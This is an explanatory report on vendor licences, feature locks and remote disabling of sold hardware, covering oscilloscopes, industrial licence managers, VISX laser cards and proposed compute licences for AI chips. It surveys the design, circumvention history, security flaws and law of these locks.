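# Vendor-controlled licences and remote disabling of purchased hardware, and what they imply for AI chips

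## How a maker can keep control of equipment it has sold

Many makers of electronic equipment can still switch its functions on, limit them or switch them off after selling it. The buyer owns the machine, but some of its functions depend on a code, file or message that only the maker, or somebody the maker has authorised, can supply. A small, accidental example occurred in March 2025 with the second-generation Chromecast, a Google device from 2015 that plays video from a phone on a television. 9to5Google's *[Fixed] Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can't Cast in 'Untrusted' outage* (2025) reported that the device stopped accepting video, and phone apps labelled it "untrusted", although its screensaver still showed photographs, the time and the weather. The hardware had not broken, but according to Dataconomy's *Your Chromecast might work again* (2025), an authentication certificate, a signed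 file that identifies a device as genuine and has an end date, had expired after ten years.

Makers of test instruments, medical devices, cars, tractors and processors have built the same dependence into their products on purpose, and researchers have proposed it for AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), for example, describes licences that work as temporary passwords. Each would unlock a set amount of computing. Once that was used up, the chip would shut down or slow down until its operator obtained another licence.

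### Why makers keep control

Makers lock hardware partly to save on production. Building one version of a machine is often cheaper than building several, so the maker puts the full hardware into every unit and locks part of it in the cheaper model. A customer who later needs more can buy a code to unlock it. Locks also provide security for loans, because a lender can remotely switch off a phone or a solar kit without sending anyone to collect it. They may deter theft, since a stolen machine that will not run is hard to resell, and they let the maker influence who repairs the product. Makers tend to defend this control over repairs on safety grounds, while independent repairers see it as a way for makers to keep service revenue.

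Export rules are another reason to keep control of equipment after a sale. A government that permits a sale to one country has little control over the goods once somebody resells them to another, but a licence requirement still applies after the hardware is resold. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, adds that chip makers might accept such a lock if it let them sell to customers they couldn't otherwise reach under export controls.

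Whom the lock must resist depends on the motive. An anti-theft lock has to stop a thief, while a lock that separates price levels, secures a loan or controls repair has to stop the lawful owner, who has the machine on the premises and as much time as it takes to defeat the lock.

### Four forms of control

The simplest form of control is a permanent unlock. The maker restricts a function with a feature lock, which can be in software, circuitry or firmware (the low-level program stored in the device). An activation key, usually a code or signed file made for one unit, removes the restriction permanently. After that, the maker cannot control the function unless it issues new firmware that ignores the key.

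An operating licence, by contrast, is a permission that the device needs in order to keep working, and it expires. It can expire on a set date, as web certificates do. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that each certificate has two date fields, one for the start of its validity and one for the end. A licence can also expire after a set amount of use, which the device must meter by counting hours, procedures or clock cycles (the ticks of a processor). If a machine stands idle for a month, its owner loses a month of a dated licence but none of a metered one.

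A device with a remote stop command works without permission until it receives a message that disables it, wholly or in part.

Makers can combine these forms, and a product's label does not always show which one it uses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests a security processor that would block an AI chip unless the owner installed a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. Each update would be a permission that expires, although few people would call it a licence. When a permission expires, a device might stop altogether or allow only a basic set of uses.

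### The parts of a licence check

Each unit first needs its own identity, a number or secret key that the factory writes into the chip and that is hard to change. Without it, as Petrie points out, a single licence would work on thousands of units.

A digital signature shows that the licence comes from the licensing authority, meaning whoever has the right to grant it. This may be the maker, a lender, a regulator or several of them jointly. The authority holds a private key, a very large secret number, and uses it to compute the signature from the exact contents of the licence. The device holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. If anyone alters even one character of the licence, the check fails. If the scheme instead used the same secret to make and check codes, every device sold would contain the secret needed to forge licences.

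The licence check is part of the firmware, so an owner who could load altered firmware could remove it. Secure boot guards against this by verifying at start-up that the maker has signed the firmware, and the device runs nothing else. An owner could still load one of the maker's earlier releases, which are validly signed but may have a faulty licence check or none at all. Rollback protection blocks these with a counter that can only increase. The device will not load firmware whose version number is below the counter.

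Metering requires memory that the owner cannot rewrite. The device has to record which licences it has used and how much of the current one remains. If the owner can restore an earlier copy of that record, they can use one licence indefinitely. Signing the record alone does not prevent this, because the earlier copy also has a valid signature. Petrie prefers to add a second counter that can only increase.

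A licence with an end date requires a trusted clock, because an owner who can set the clock back can keep the licence from expiring. The device needs either an internal clock that the owner cannot adjust or a signed time message from outside, which requires a connection. Petrie's design counts clock cycles instead of tracking the time of day.

The last part is attestation, in which the device reports its identity and firmware version to the authority. The device signs the report with its own private key, and the maker keeps the matching public key for every unit on file. Before granting another licence, the authority can use the report to check whether the device still runs firmware that enforces the licence.

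### One licence from request to use

Petrie's scheme is meant for AI chips, but its outline would work for most equipment. The owner reads each device's identity number and sends it to the licensing authority, by e-mail if necessary, perhaps with details of the purpose and location of the work. If the authority approves, it creates and signs a small file containing the device's identity, a licence number and a usage allowance, and sends it back for the owner to copy to the device. The scheme is called offline licensing because none of these steps requires a live connection. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running continuously at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use up in a little under eight days.

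Once the device has passed secure boot, it tests the file:

- The identity in the licence must match its own.
- The licence number must be higher than that of any licence it has used before.
- The allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for example).
- The signature must fit both the contents and the authority's public key.

If all four tests succeed, the device records the licence number as used, adds the allowance to its meter and begins work. The meter counts down with every cycle. When it reaches zero, the device halts and searches its memory for an unused licence. If it finds none, it reports this and does no more computing.

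The authority's public key is stored in the firmware, which is protected by the maker's signature. Whoever signs the firmware can therefore replace that key or remove the check altogether. Even if a regulator grants the licences, the maker can still undo the arrangement.

### Refusing a renewal and sending a stop command

An authority can end somebody's use of a machine by sending a stop command or by declining to renew a licence. The owner controls the machine's cable, network and radio reception, and so can block a stop command, even without being able to read it, and keep the machine running. Blocking messages does not help the owner renew a licence, because renewal requires a new file signed with the authority's private key. Petrie and colleagues conclude that a licence which the authority can decline to renew is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. A maker could design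 a device to stop after a long enough silence, but each message that ends the silence would then work as a licence renewal.

Web certificates use both methods in practice. A browser uses a certificate to check that a site is the one the user meant to reach. If someone steals the site's private key, the issuer should revoke the certificate before it expires, and some browsers query the issuer to check whether it has. Many programs accept the certificate if they get no answer. As APNIC notes, an attacker on the path between the user and the issuer can therefore block the query, and the program will accept the revoked certificate.

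Browsers had a practical reason to accept a certificate when they could not check whether it had been revoked. *Towards Short-Lived Certificates*, by Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, gives the example of a traveller at an airport who must pay for internet access before there is any connection over which to check the payment page. Browsers reject expired certificates by default, without needing a query. Adam Langley of Google, quoted by APNIC, concluded: "If you want to 'revoke' a certificate, just stop renewing it." Let's Encrypt, the issuer with the highest volume, now offers certificates that last only 160 hours. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) gives the unreliability of revocation as one of the reasons.

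The case against the stop command is, if anything, stronger for equipment than for the web, because a web attacker has to get between two honest parties, while a machine's owner already controls its connection. Live queries also reveal more than a licence delivered as a file. A certificate issuer that answers such queries can see who visits which site and when, and a maker that approved every start of a machine would learn a good deal about the owner's business.

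Refusing renewal is slow, however, because it takes effect only when the current licence runs out. APNIC doubts that the web's current move from 90-day to 45-day certificates will help much, because attackers now finish their work in minutes. Owners can lengthen the delay by saving up licences. To counter this, Petrie suggests that the authority require attestation that a device has used its earlier licences before granting more.

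The greater harm is to honest owners, whose machines also stop if a renewal fails for any reason. Nobody had decided to revoke anything when the Chromecast outage began on March 9, 2025. Corrected firmware was reaching devices by March 14, but owners who had tried a factory reset, the obvious remedy, could not set the device up again without a new version of Google's app. That version became widely available only on March 19, according to 9to5Google. The replacement certificate runs until 2045.

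Early renewal reduces this risk. In the scheme of Topalovic and colleagues, a website fetches a new four-day certificate every day, which leaves a few days for repairs if an attempt fails. Petrie would let a chip store several licences at once. But a machine that can run for three days after a failed renewal can also run that long after the licensing authority refuses to renew its licence. If the authority goes out of business and nobody takes over its key, a machine that needs an operating licence will still stop once its stored licences expire, whereas one with an activation key already installed would keep working.

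### Class breaks

A lock is also less valuable if breaking it on one unit makes it easier to break on the others. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) illustrates this with door locks. Someone who picks a mechanical lock needs skill and time, and has to start again on the next lock of the same design. But one person may find a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks that lets them make a key card for every door, and can then share the method as software that people without the skill can use. A flaw that defeats the lock on every unit of a model is called a class break.

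A licence check can be defeated on one chip or on many at once. Tampering with the wiring of one chip's meter frees only that chip, so Petrie worries less about delicate physical attacks than about cheap ones that work on thousands of chips. If the authority's private key leaks, anyone can issue valid licences for every unit, and a leak of the maker's signing key would let attackers pass off altered firmware as genuine. A flaw in one official firmware release is nearly as bad, because it remains open on every unit whose rollback counter still accepts that release. To guard against a leaked licensing key, Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two thirds of an approved group. A corrected release and a higher counter would fix the firmware flaw, but an owner who profits from the flaw has no reason to install either unless something forces the update.

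Remote disabling carries the opposite danger, that an attacker could use the maker's command to stop all its machines at once. Schneier also mentions an attacker who disables every car at once over the internet. An attack that only took a licensing authority offline would do its damage more gradually, as licences ran out.

### What anti-circumvention law forbids

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act gives many of these locks legal protection. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* sets out the statute, which forbids anyone to circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The ban can apply to machinery because copyright protects computer programs, including firmware. Circumventing a measure means decrypting, avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without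 the copyright owner's authority; on the wording alone, a person can do that to a machine they have paid for without copying anything. Two further bans cover the trade in tools that defeat access controls and in tools that defeat measures protecting a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to control copying. They apply if the tool's primary purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller knowingly markets it for circumvention. Statutory damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act or device, and a wilful violation for profit can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000 for a first offence. Standing exceptions cover, within limits, work on interoperability, encryption research and security testing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt further classes of works, but these exemptions lift only the ban on circumvention,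 so an owner may be free to unlock a machine while nobody may lawfully sell the tool for it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have contested and the Office will consider afresh.

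## Paid options in test instruments and industrial controllers

An oscilloscope graphs an electrical signal over time, and engineers use it to find faults in circuits. Its price depends largely on its bandwidth, the highest frequency it can show accurately, measured in megahertz (MHz, millions of cycles per second). A maker can sell one circuit board at several bandwidths by putting a feature lock on the cheaper versions. The Chinese maker Rigol has done this since at least 2010, and owners have unlocked one product family after another.

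### One circuit board at several prices

Rigol's DS1052E, a 50 MHz oscilloscope in its DS1000 family, cost $400 less than the 100 MHz version. *50MHz To 100Mhz Scope Conversion* (2010), on the electronics hobbyist website Hackaday, described how one owner traced the cheaper model's circuit and found that a filter limited its bandwidth, so the lock depended on buyers not opening the case. Three weeks later, Hackaday's *Update 50MHz To 100MHz Scope Conversion* (2010) covered a way to do the conversion through software alone. One reader was glad he had waited for this method, because he could undo a software change if the oscilloscope began to malfunction.

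Rigol's DS2000 oscilloscopes were locked in software from the start. According to Hackaday's *A Keygen For The Rigol 2000-series Scopes*, the 70 MHz DS2072 at $800 and the 200 MHz DS2202 at $1,600 had the same hardware and differed only in a few bits of memory, which the right activation key would change. Owners typed the keys through the instrument's menus. For a related model, the key has 28 characters in four groups of seven, according to *Rigol MSO2102A Oscilloscopes*, a page from a University of Trento teaching laboratory.

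### Why owners could forge the typed codes

Each code contained a digital signature, made with Rigol's private key, over the instrument's serial number and the option the customer had bought. The design is sound in principle, because the instrument holds only the public key. But people had to enter the code by hand, so the code and its signature had to be short, and a short signature requires a small key.

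Each character from an alphabet of 32 letters and digits holds 5 bits, so a 28-character code holds 140 bits. An elliptic-curve signature usually consists of two numbers, each about as long as the key. Rigol's 56-bit keys therefore gave signatures of about 112 bits, or 23 characters, which left five characters for details such as the option. With a 256-bit key, a common size today, the signature alone would fill 103 characters.

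A small key is also easier to find. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a very large set of points and a rule for adding one point to another. The maker picks a secret number as the private key, adds a published starting point to itself that many times, and publishes the result as the public key. Computers can do this calculation quickly for enormous numbers, but on a well-chosen curve nobody knows an efficient way to reverse it.

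For a 56-bit key, an attacker who tried every possible secret number would have about 72 quadrillion (2⁵⁶) to test. A well-known shortcut is to combine the starting point and the public key in many different ways until two combinations give the same point, which reveals the secret number. Matches come early for the same reason that, in a group of only 23 people, there is an even chance that two share a birthday. Among about 2^b points, a match becomes likely after about 2^(b/2) steps, which for 56 bits is 2²⁸, or roughly 270 million.

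| Key length | Steps to find the private key | Time at a million steps per second | Characters needed for the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 2²⁸ ≈ 270 million | 4.5 minutes | 23 |
| 112 bits | 2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,300 years | 45 |
| 160 bits | 2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 billion years | 64 |
| 256 bits | 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years | 103 |

Ten thousand computers working at that speed would find a 112-bit key in under three months, so the key is less safe than it looks in the table. Rigol would have needed a code of at least sixty characters to resist a well-equipped attacker.

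In July 2013, Hackaday's *Unlocking A Rigol Scope Once Again* reported that owners were turning the DS2072 into a DS2202 by sending it engineering unlock codes. Within weeks, forum members at EEVblog, an electronics video blog, had worked out Rigol's private key, so a program could produce a valid code for an instrument from its serial number alone. Rigol had no easy way to repair this class break, because firmware with a new public key would have rejected the codes that customers had paid for, unless Rigol reissued them.

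Rigol's later models take a licence file instead, which a Rigol manual describes as unique to each instrument. Owners of the MSO5000 series load the file from a USB stick. Because nobody has to type it, its signature can be as long as security requires. *Rigol MSO5000 Hacked, Features Unlocked* (Hackaday, 2018) reported that a group from the same forum had nevertheless enabled every paid option without a licence, including an increase in bandwidth from 70 to 350 MHz and a built-in signal generator. Rigol had left an easily guessed default password on the administrator account of the instrument's internal computer. An administrator can change the software that checks the signature, so the group did not have to attack the signature itself.

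### How owners and engineers judged the unlocking

Some people doubted that an unlocked instrument was as good as the expensive model. They suspected that Rigol took units that had failed a test at 100 MHz and sold them as 50 MHz models. When owners unlocked the later DS1054Z, a reader of Hackaday's *How To Get 50 More Zed From Your Rigol DS1054Z* (2014) pointed out that a new model name on the screen did not prove that bandwidth had increased. Another reader replied that David Jones, who runs EEVblog, had taken the instrument apart and found the same hardware in both versions.

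People also disagreed about whether unlocking options without paying was fair. One engineer whose own products had paid firmware options called it theft, arguing that the higher price pays for work on the firmware, not for parts. Others thought Rigol lost little, because professional laboratories would buy the option and most people unlocking instruments were hobbyists or students who could not have afforded it. A forged code costs the maker at most the difference in price, and only if the buyer would otherwise have paid.

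Hackaday's *Upgrading Rigol's More Expensive Oscilloscopes* (2015) went further and speculated that Rigol designed its products to attract buyers who expected a free upgrade. By then owners could turn an $800 DS2072A into the equivalent of a $2,500 model. A weak lock can be profitable if companies pay for the option and hobbyists buy the cheaper model instead of a competitor's. But this is a guess about Rigol's motive, and the evidence is mixed. The change to licence files suggests that Rigol wanted the lock to hold, though the default password suggests that it did not try very hard.

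Buyers accept these locks fairly readily. An oscilloscope without a paid option still does everything its owner bought it to do, and an activation key does not expire once installed.

### Licence managers on factory computers

Makers of industrial equipment also charge for software. A factory controller is a small, rugged computer that runs motors or opens valves, and engineers usually program it from an ordinary computer with the maker's engineering software. Many makers buy a licence manager for that software from a specialist company. This program runs in the background and checks for a signed licence file or a USB token before letting the engineering software start.

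When the lock on an oscilloscope's paid options fails, only the maker loses money. A flaw in a licence manager can harm the customer, because this software often has extensive rights on the computer and accepts messages from the network. An attacker who takes it over may gain control of the computer that engineers use to program the plant's controllers.

While testing customers' defences, researchers at the security company Kaspersky kept finding the same background program, part of a licensing product called SafeNet Sentinel, which then belonged to Gemalto. Their report *A silver bullet for the attacker* (Securelist, January 2018) cites a 2011 market study that gave Sentinel 40 per cent of the licence-control market in North America and more than 60 per cent in Europe. Products from ABB, General Electric, HP and other companies used Sentinel.

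The researchers found 14 flaws. Some let an attacker run code remotely with the highest Windows privileges, while others only let them crash the program. Gemalto had disguised the program's code to make it hard to study, but had left out standard protections against memory errors that would have made customers harder to attack.

Connecting a token could also expose a computer that had been closed to the network. If the computer had internet access, Windows installed the Sentinel software the first time someone plugged in a token, even while the screen was locked. The software then began accepting network connections, and some ways of installing it also opened the computer's firewall. Removing the token did not remove the software.

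The flaws took months to fix, and word of the fix spread slowly. Kaspersky reported the first 11 flaws in early 2017 and learned only in late June, after repeated requests, that Gemalto had released a fix. Gemalto's July notice to customers about a new version did not mention the flaws. After Kaspersky published some of its findings, it heard from several software developers who used Sentinel. They had not known of the problem and were still using vulnerable versions. ICS-CERT's *Gemalto Sentinel License Manager*, a US government advisory, dates the corrected version to July 2017. The automation company Rockwell did not warn its own customers until April 2020, in *FactoryTalk Activation Affected by Sentinel LDK Vulnerabilities*. That notice listed ten flaws with severity scores of up to 9.9 on the industry's ten-point scale. The flaws affected only customers who kept their licences on tokens.

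### CodeMeter

CodeMeter, made by the German company Wibu-Systems, is another licence manager that many industrial suppliers build into their products. In 2020 the industrial security company Claroty disclosed six flaws in it. CISA's *Wibu-Systems CodeMeter (Update F)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, scores them between 7.4 and 10.0:

| Severity | What was wrong | What an attacker could do |
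|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | The program did not check the stated length of incoming messages | Corrupt its memory and possibly run code from a distance |
| 9.4 | The encryption of its network messages was weak | Send it commands without logging in |
| 8.1 | It accepted requests from web pages | Use a malicious website to change or add licences |
| 7.5 | It did not check lengths inside licence files | Crash it with a malformed licence |
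| 7.5 | It mishandled certain messages | Read parts of its memory |
| 7.4 | The signature check on some licence files was faulty | Forge a licence in the name of a real software maker |

The weak encryption resembled Rigol's problem, but the cause was a programming error rather than the length of a code. Finding the key, which might have taken days, took a few seconds. Besides giving free access to software, forged licences could be used in attacks. By combining flaws, Claroty's researchers could sign their own licences and place them on a computer whose user had only visited a website. A licence built to crash the program could halt equipment that depended on the program. In Claroty's scenario, an engineer follows a link in a convincing e-mail or visits a compromised forum about controllers, and the attacker moves from the engineer's laptop to the plant. The attacker might then install ransomware,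 which locks data until the victim pays, or alter the physical process.

CISA's advisory links to notices from 15 suppliers, including ABB, Bosch, Rockwell, Schneider Electric, Siemens and the medical equipment maker Dräger. CodeMeter had spread the same flaws through competing companies' products. WAGO's *Vulnerable WIBU-SYSTEMS Codemeter installed through e!COCKPIT* (2020) states that the company's controllers were safe, but that every current installer for its engineering software contained a vulnerable copy of CodeMeter, which WAGO had included for compatibility with another company's software store.

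Wibu-Systems had a fixed version of CodeMeter ready on 11 August 2020, before Claroty published its findings. Each supplier then had to add it to its own installers, and customers had to learn that they were running CodeMeter, which many had never heard of. Some suppliers let customers update CodeMeter separately, which was quicker. CISA knew of no public attack code for these flaws.

### Flaws since 2023

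Researchers and suppliers have kept finding flaws in CodeMeter. SecurityWeek's *ICS Patch Tuesday* (2023) reported a critical flaw in several Siemens products that let an attacker run code over the network without logging in. A flaw from 2025 scored 8.2 for severity but was harder to exploit, because it gave extra rights only to someone already working at the computer, and only after a particular kind of installation. CISA's *Siemens Wibu CodeMeter Runtime* noted that nobody could exploit it remotely and that the agency had received no reports of attacks. Siemens (2025) published its first notice on 12 August 2025 but did not add the fix for the last affected product until 8 September 2026, almost 13 months later. *Multiple products affected by Wibu CodeMeter vulnerability* (2026), which the machine-tool maker TRUMPF published in February, describes what appears to be the same flaw.

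In August 2026 Wibu-Systems repaired five more flaws in CodeMeter. *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in CodeMeter Runtime van Wibu-Systems* (2026), from the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NL), scores them between 7.5 and 8.6. One let a remote attacker reach confidential settings and take control of the program's administration page. *WIBU CodeMeter Runtime* (2026), a notice from Vector, which uses CodeMeter in its products, explains that the flaws open to network attack matter only where one computer hands out licences to others, which is not the default. That limits the number of computers at risk, but a company that keeps its licences on a central server is exposed. Siemens repaired its own licence server in the same month. One flaw there, scored at 7.5, let a remote attacker read files without logging in.

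None of these notices reports a break-in at a plant. But in September 2025, criminals entered company networks through a licence check in GoAnywhere, Fortra's file-transfer program for businesses. GoAnywhere is office software, but the flaw was in the component that processes licence replies. According to Microsoft, an attacker who forged the signature on such a reply could send the program their own data and possibly run commands on the server. The flaw had a severity score of 10.0. Decipher's *Attackers Exploit Critical GoAnywhere Bug to Spread Medusa Ransomware* (2025) cites evidence of attacks from 10 September, eight days before Fortra released a fix. Microsoft found related activity in several organisations and ransomware in one of them.

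In both GoAnywhere and CodeMeter, a forged licence that passed the signature check could carry an attack as well as deprive the supplier of fees. The supplier chooses the licence manager and earns the fees it protects, but the customer bears the damage from a break-in. If customers remove the licence manager, the software they paid for may not start. Kaspersky advised Sentinel users to block the licence manager's connections at the edge of their networks, but only if this did not interfere with their business.

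## Per-use licences and locked functions in medical equipment

A surgeon who bought an excimer laser in the 1990s still had to pay for each operation. The laser corrects sight by removing very thin layers of the cornea, the clear front of the eye. The first two US makers, VISX of California and Summit Technology of Massachusetts, charged about $250 per procedure. VISX collected the fee by selling cards, and the laser would not operate without one, according to the company's annual report for 2001 (*Form 10-K*, 2002).

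### How a card metered operations

Each card was a licence for one operation. *Ophthalmological surgery technique with active patient data card* (McMillen, Clapham and Munnerlyn, 2002), a VISX patent that dates back to a 1991 application, describes the design. The card was the size of a credit card and could hold more than four megabytes. VISX, or "some other control agency", would write an authorisation code and the serial number of one laser on it, so that it would work only on that laser. The issuer could also add the names of authorised surgeons, the patient's prescription and software for the laser.

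The surgeon's staff put the card into a reader connected to the laser. If the system recognised the card, it unlocked the laser for normal use. During the operation it recorded the settings on the card, and the surgeon could fire a test shot at a patch of plastic that reacts to the beam much as the cornea does. Afterwards the system permanently marked the card so that it could not be used for another operation.

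VISX's inventors preferred an optical card, on which a machine can write data but not erase it. The card therefore held a record of its own use, and nobody could reset a used card. The design still depended on outsiders being unable to make a new card with valid contents. The patent also allowed for a magnetic card, which is easier to rewrite, and the cards VISX sold may have differed from the patent in other ways.

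The fee mattered more to VISX than the price of the laser. VISX's *Form 10-K* (2004) gives these figures for 2003:

| Source of revenue | Revenue | Direct cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and other revenue | $87.4 million | $3.5 million | 96% |
| Lasers and other systems | $38.2 million | $35.3 million | 8% |
| Service and parts | $18.3 million | $13.2 million | 28% |

VISX sold its machines at little more than cost and made over 90% of its gross profit from licences, most of them for single procedures. The card also let VISX charge different prices for the same work. For a standard operation, American surgeons paid a licence fee plus $10 for the card, while surgeons abroad paid only a small charge for the card. For a newer treatment tailored to measurements of the individual eye, VISX charged Americans more than twice its standard fee.

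### What the competition regulator objected to

In June 1992, before either company could sell its laser for sight correction in the United States, VISX and Summit put at least 25 patents into a partnership called Pillar Point Partners. Each company had to pay the partnership a fee every time one of its customers operated with its laser. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Summit Technology, Inc. a Corporation, and VISX, Inc* (1998), each company proposed a fee between $30 and $250, and the higher one applied to both.

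Under that rule, neither company could lower the fee alone. If VISX proposed $100 and Summit $250, VISX still owed the partnership $250 for every operation, although it shared in the proceeds as a partner. Neither company therefore had a reason to charge doctors less than $250, according to a press release from the FTC (1998). Each could also veto a licence to any other manufacturer. The commission estimated that the arrangement had probably cost customers more than $10.5 million in 1996 and more than $30 million in 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *FTC Accuses Laser Makers of Price-Fixing* reported that the commissioners voted 5 to 0 to bring the case.

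The commission did not object to metering as such. Its proposed remedies would have stopped the companies from agreeing on a fee with each other but let each charge its own. The commission threatened the fee more directly with a separate allegation that VISX had obtained a key patent by deceiving the patent office. It wanted to bar VISX from enforcing that patent or collecting royalties on it.

VISX and Summit dissolved the partnership in June 1998. Healio's *Visx, Summit dissolve Pillar Point Partners* (1998) reported that VISX paid Summit $35 million to settle their disputes, and that each gave the other free use of its patents. A final order in March 1999 settled the price-fixing charges. The FTC's case summary, *In the Matter of Summit Technology, Inc., and VISX, Inc*, records that a judge dismissed the fraud charges in June 1999 because there was not enough evidence that anyone had wilfully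 withheld information. The commission dropped the rest of the case in 2001, after the patent office had re-examined the patent.

### Why the fee fell, and why surgeons kept paying

Ending the partnership did not make operations cheaper. *Pillar Point gone, but anti-trust suits plod on* (Ocular Surgery News, November 1999) put the price of a VISX card at $260. Summit charged $250 for correcting short sight and $275 if the surgeon also corrected astigmatism, which required an additional disk.

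On 22 February 2000, VISX cut its per-operation fee from $250 to $100, plus $10 for each card, and Summit matched the cut the next day for its main laser, according to Healio's *Excimer industry shaken after tumultuous week*. In Ophthalmology Management, VISX said it wanted to make the treatment affordable to more people. Competition was probably another reason. The Japanese company Nidek, which charged no per-operation fee, had received US approval for its laser in December 1998, and two more competitors won approval between late 1999 and February 2000. VISX's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2000, from $268.7 million to $190.2 million.

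The price cut also showed a risk of buying licences in advance. Kenneth York, a surgeon in California, tried to return 28 cards he had bought at the old price. He sued, claiming VISX had offered him a credit of only $100 per card. If he had paid $250 for each, he stood to lose $4,200. VISX had also ended free retreatment, so surgeons now had to pay again to correct an earlier result.

Surgeons disliked the fee. John Wipfler, who ran an eye surgery centre in Maine, told Ocular Surgery News that his doctors considered it "a fairly raw deal". Some surgeons and clinics sued, arguing that competition would have lowered the fee and seeking to recover the difference. They did not ask the court to abolish it. VISX paid about $37.8 million to settle the class actions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Visx*.

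Most surgeons nevertheless kept using VISX lasers. VISX's share of US procedures had been 60 per cent or more since 1997, according to its report for 2003, which cited the research firm MarketScope. This is weak evidence that surgeons accepted the fee, because switching to Nidek could mean a lawsuit. VISX sued Nidek for patent infringement, and in 1999 it also filed four suits against clinics and surgeons who used Nidek's machines. Two other competitors, Bausch & Lomb and LaserSight, settled disputes with VISX in 2001 by agreeing to pay it a royalty for every US procedure. VISX therefore collected the fee from its own customers through the cards, while its patents made the fee harder to avoid by buying another laser. Patients usually bore the cost, because insurance seldom covered the operation.

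### The cards from Bermuda

The known case of tampering involved a medical limit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, at first allowed the laser to correct short sight only up to –6 dioptres (the unit of lens power). The FDA normally states such limits on a device's label, but here it also relied on software. Scrip's *Laser Vision Centers Inc* reported that in 1996 the agency had made VISX change its laser's software to restrict the treatments surgeons could perform.

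LaserVision Centers, a St. Louis chain that used VISX lasers, got around the limit. Healio's *LaserVision settles FDA complaint about ‘Bermuda cards’* (2001) reported that the cards went to Bermuda, where someone re-coded them to let the laser work to its full potential. The chain's centres used these "international cards" from 1996 until early 1998. In April 2000 the FDA sought $5 million in penalties, $1 million each from the company and four of its executives, arguing that the cards had adulterated the devices. The company and executives settled in January 2001 for $1.5 million, including $500,000 from the executives, with no finding of wrongdoing.

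LaserVision argued that a label leaves the doctor free to decide what a particular patient needs, whereas software takes that decision away. It said it had supplied the cards only when surgeons asked for them, and claimed that other operators had exceeded the limit without facing any action. LaserVision was a defendant, and as a chain of laser centres it stood to gain more patients from the higher range. The FDA approved treatment of stronger short sight in January 1998, but this does not show that waiting for the evidence was wrong.

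The patent had already provided for this second use of the card. One claim covers a card that the system permanently alters after use so that a regulatory agency can control laser procedures. A card could therefore enforce a safety limit as easily as it collected a fee, and owners had different reasons to defeat it in each case. LaserVision's surgeons could present their use of re-coded cards as medical judgement, but a clinic that forged cards to save $250 could not have defended itself that way.

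Reports from the period describe re-coded cards but apparently no trade in counterfeit ones, although clinics had a large incentive to cheat. A clinic that performed 1,000 operations a year owed $250,000 in fees, far more than the few hundred dollars a hobbyist saved by unlocking a Rigol oscilloscope. Counterfeiting was most likely deterred because clinics were easy to identify and had much to lose. VISX installed and serviced the lasers, trained the staff and knew how many cards each customer bought, so a busy clinic that ordered few cards would have stood out.

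### Locked modes in a sleep-apnoea machine

ResMed's AirSense 10 treats sleep apnoea, in which a sleeper's airway repeatedly closes, by blowing air through a mask at enough pressure to keep the airway open. In 2020, when hospitals feared that Covid-19 would leave them short of ventilators, a project called Airbreak reported that the machine's firmware blocked breathing modes that ResMed sold in more expensive models. If so, ResMed used the same kind of feature lock as Rigol.

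The owner of an oscilloscope can check whether an unlocked function works by measuring a known signal, and a failure does little harm. A breathing mode is harder to judge. Someone with sleep apnoea breathes unaided and can take off the mask if the machine fails, but a patient whose lungs are failing may be unable to do either. That patient's machine also needs alarms that staff will hear, and it must cope with leaks and hours of continuous use. Running the withheld modes on a cheaper machine shows that its firmware was blocking them, but not that the altered machine can safely support a patient. Showing that takes tests of the whole device and evidence from patients.

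Safety can therefore be a real reason for a lock that also protects a higher price. If two models have different alarms or sensors, the maker can identify the difference and regulators can test it. If only the firmware differs, the maker could unlock the extra modes in an emergency and take responsibility for them, which would be safer than hospitals relying on firmware altered by outsiders.

### Service keys and the repair exemption

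Another kind of lock affects hospital equipment repairs. Technicians use service software built into scanners and ventilators to read fault records, run tests and recalibrate the machine after replacing a part. A manufacturer can require a key for this software and give it only to its own engineers, or set the key to expire. The lock doesn't prevent the machine from being used on patients, but the hospital's technicians or an independent company may be unable to finish a repair. Some train manufacturers have been accused of going further and disabling the trains themselves.

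Section 1201 has had an exemption for repairing medical devices since 2021. The Librarian of Congress renewed it in 2024, and opponents are contesting its renewal in the 2027 round.

Even while it lasts, the exemption helps some hospitals much more than others, because selling unlocking tools is still banned. A large hospital group may employ someone who can unlock the equipment, while a small hospital has to find an outside technician who already has a way to do it. The exemption also does not require the manufacturer to provide keys, manuals or spare parts.

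Manufacturers argue that a badly repaired scanner or ventilator can injure someone, and that they cannot take responsibility for work they did not supervise. But waiting for the manufacturer's engineer can also harm patients if the hospital has no spare machine. Issuing keys to any suitably trained technician would address much of the safety concern. Restricting keys to the manufacturer's own staff goes further, and also protects its income from service contracts.

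### When a licence runs out on a device in use

The laser card suggests that a licence should lapse only between operations, never during one. VISX's system checked the card before the operation and cancelled the card afterwards. A surgeon without a valid card could not begin, which was inconvenient but not dangerous, because the operation was elective and could be postponed. If VISX had sold laser time by the second, a licence might have run out between pulses and left a cornea partly reshaped. A standard operation took only about 15 to 40 seconds, so VISX gave up almost no control by charging for the whole procedure.

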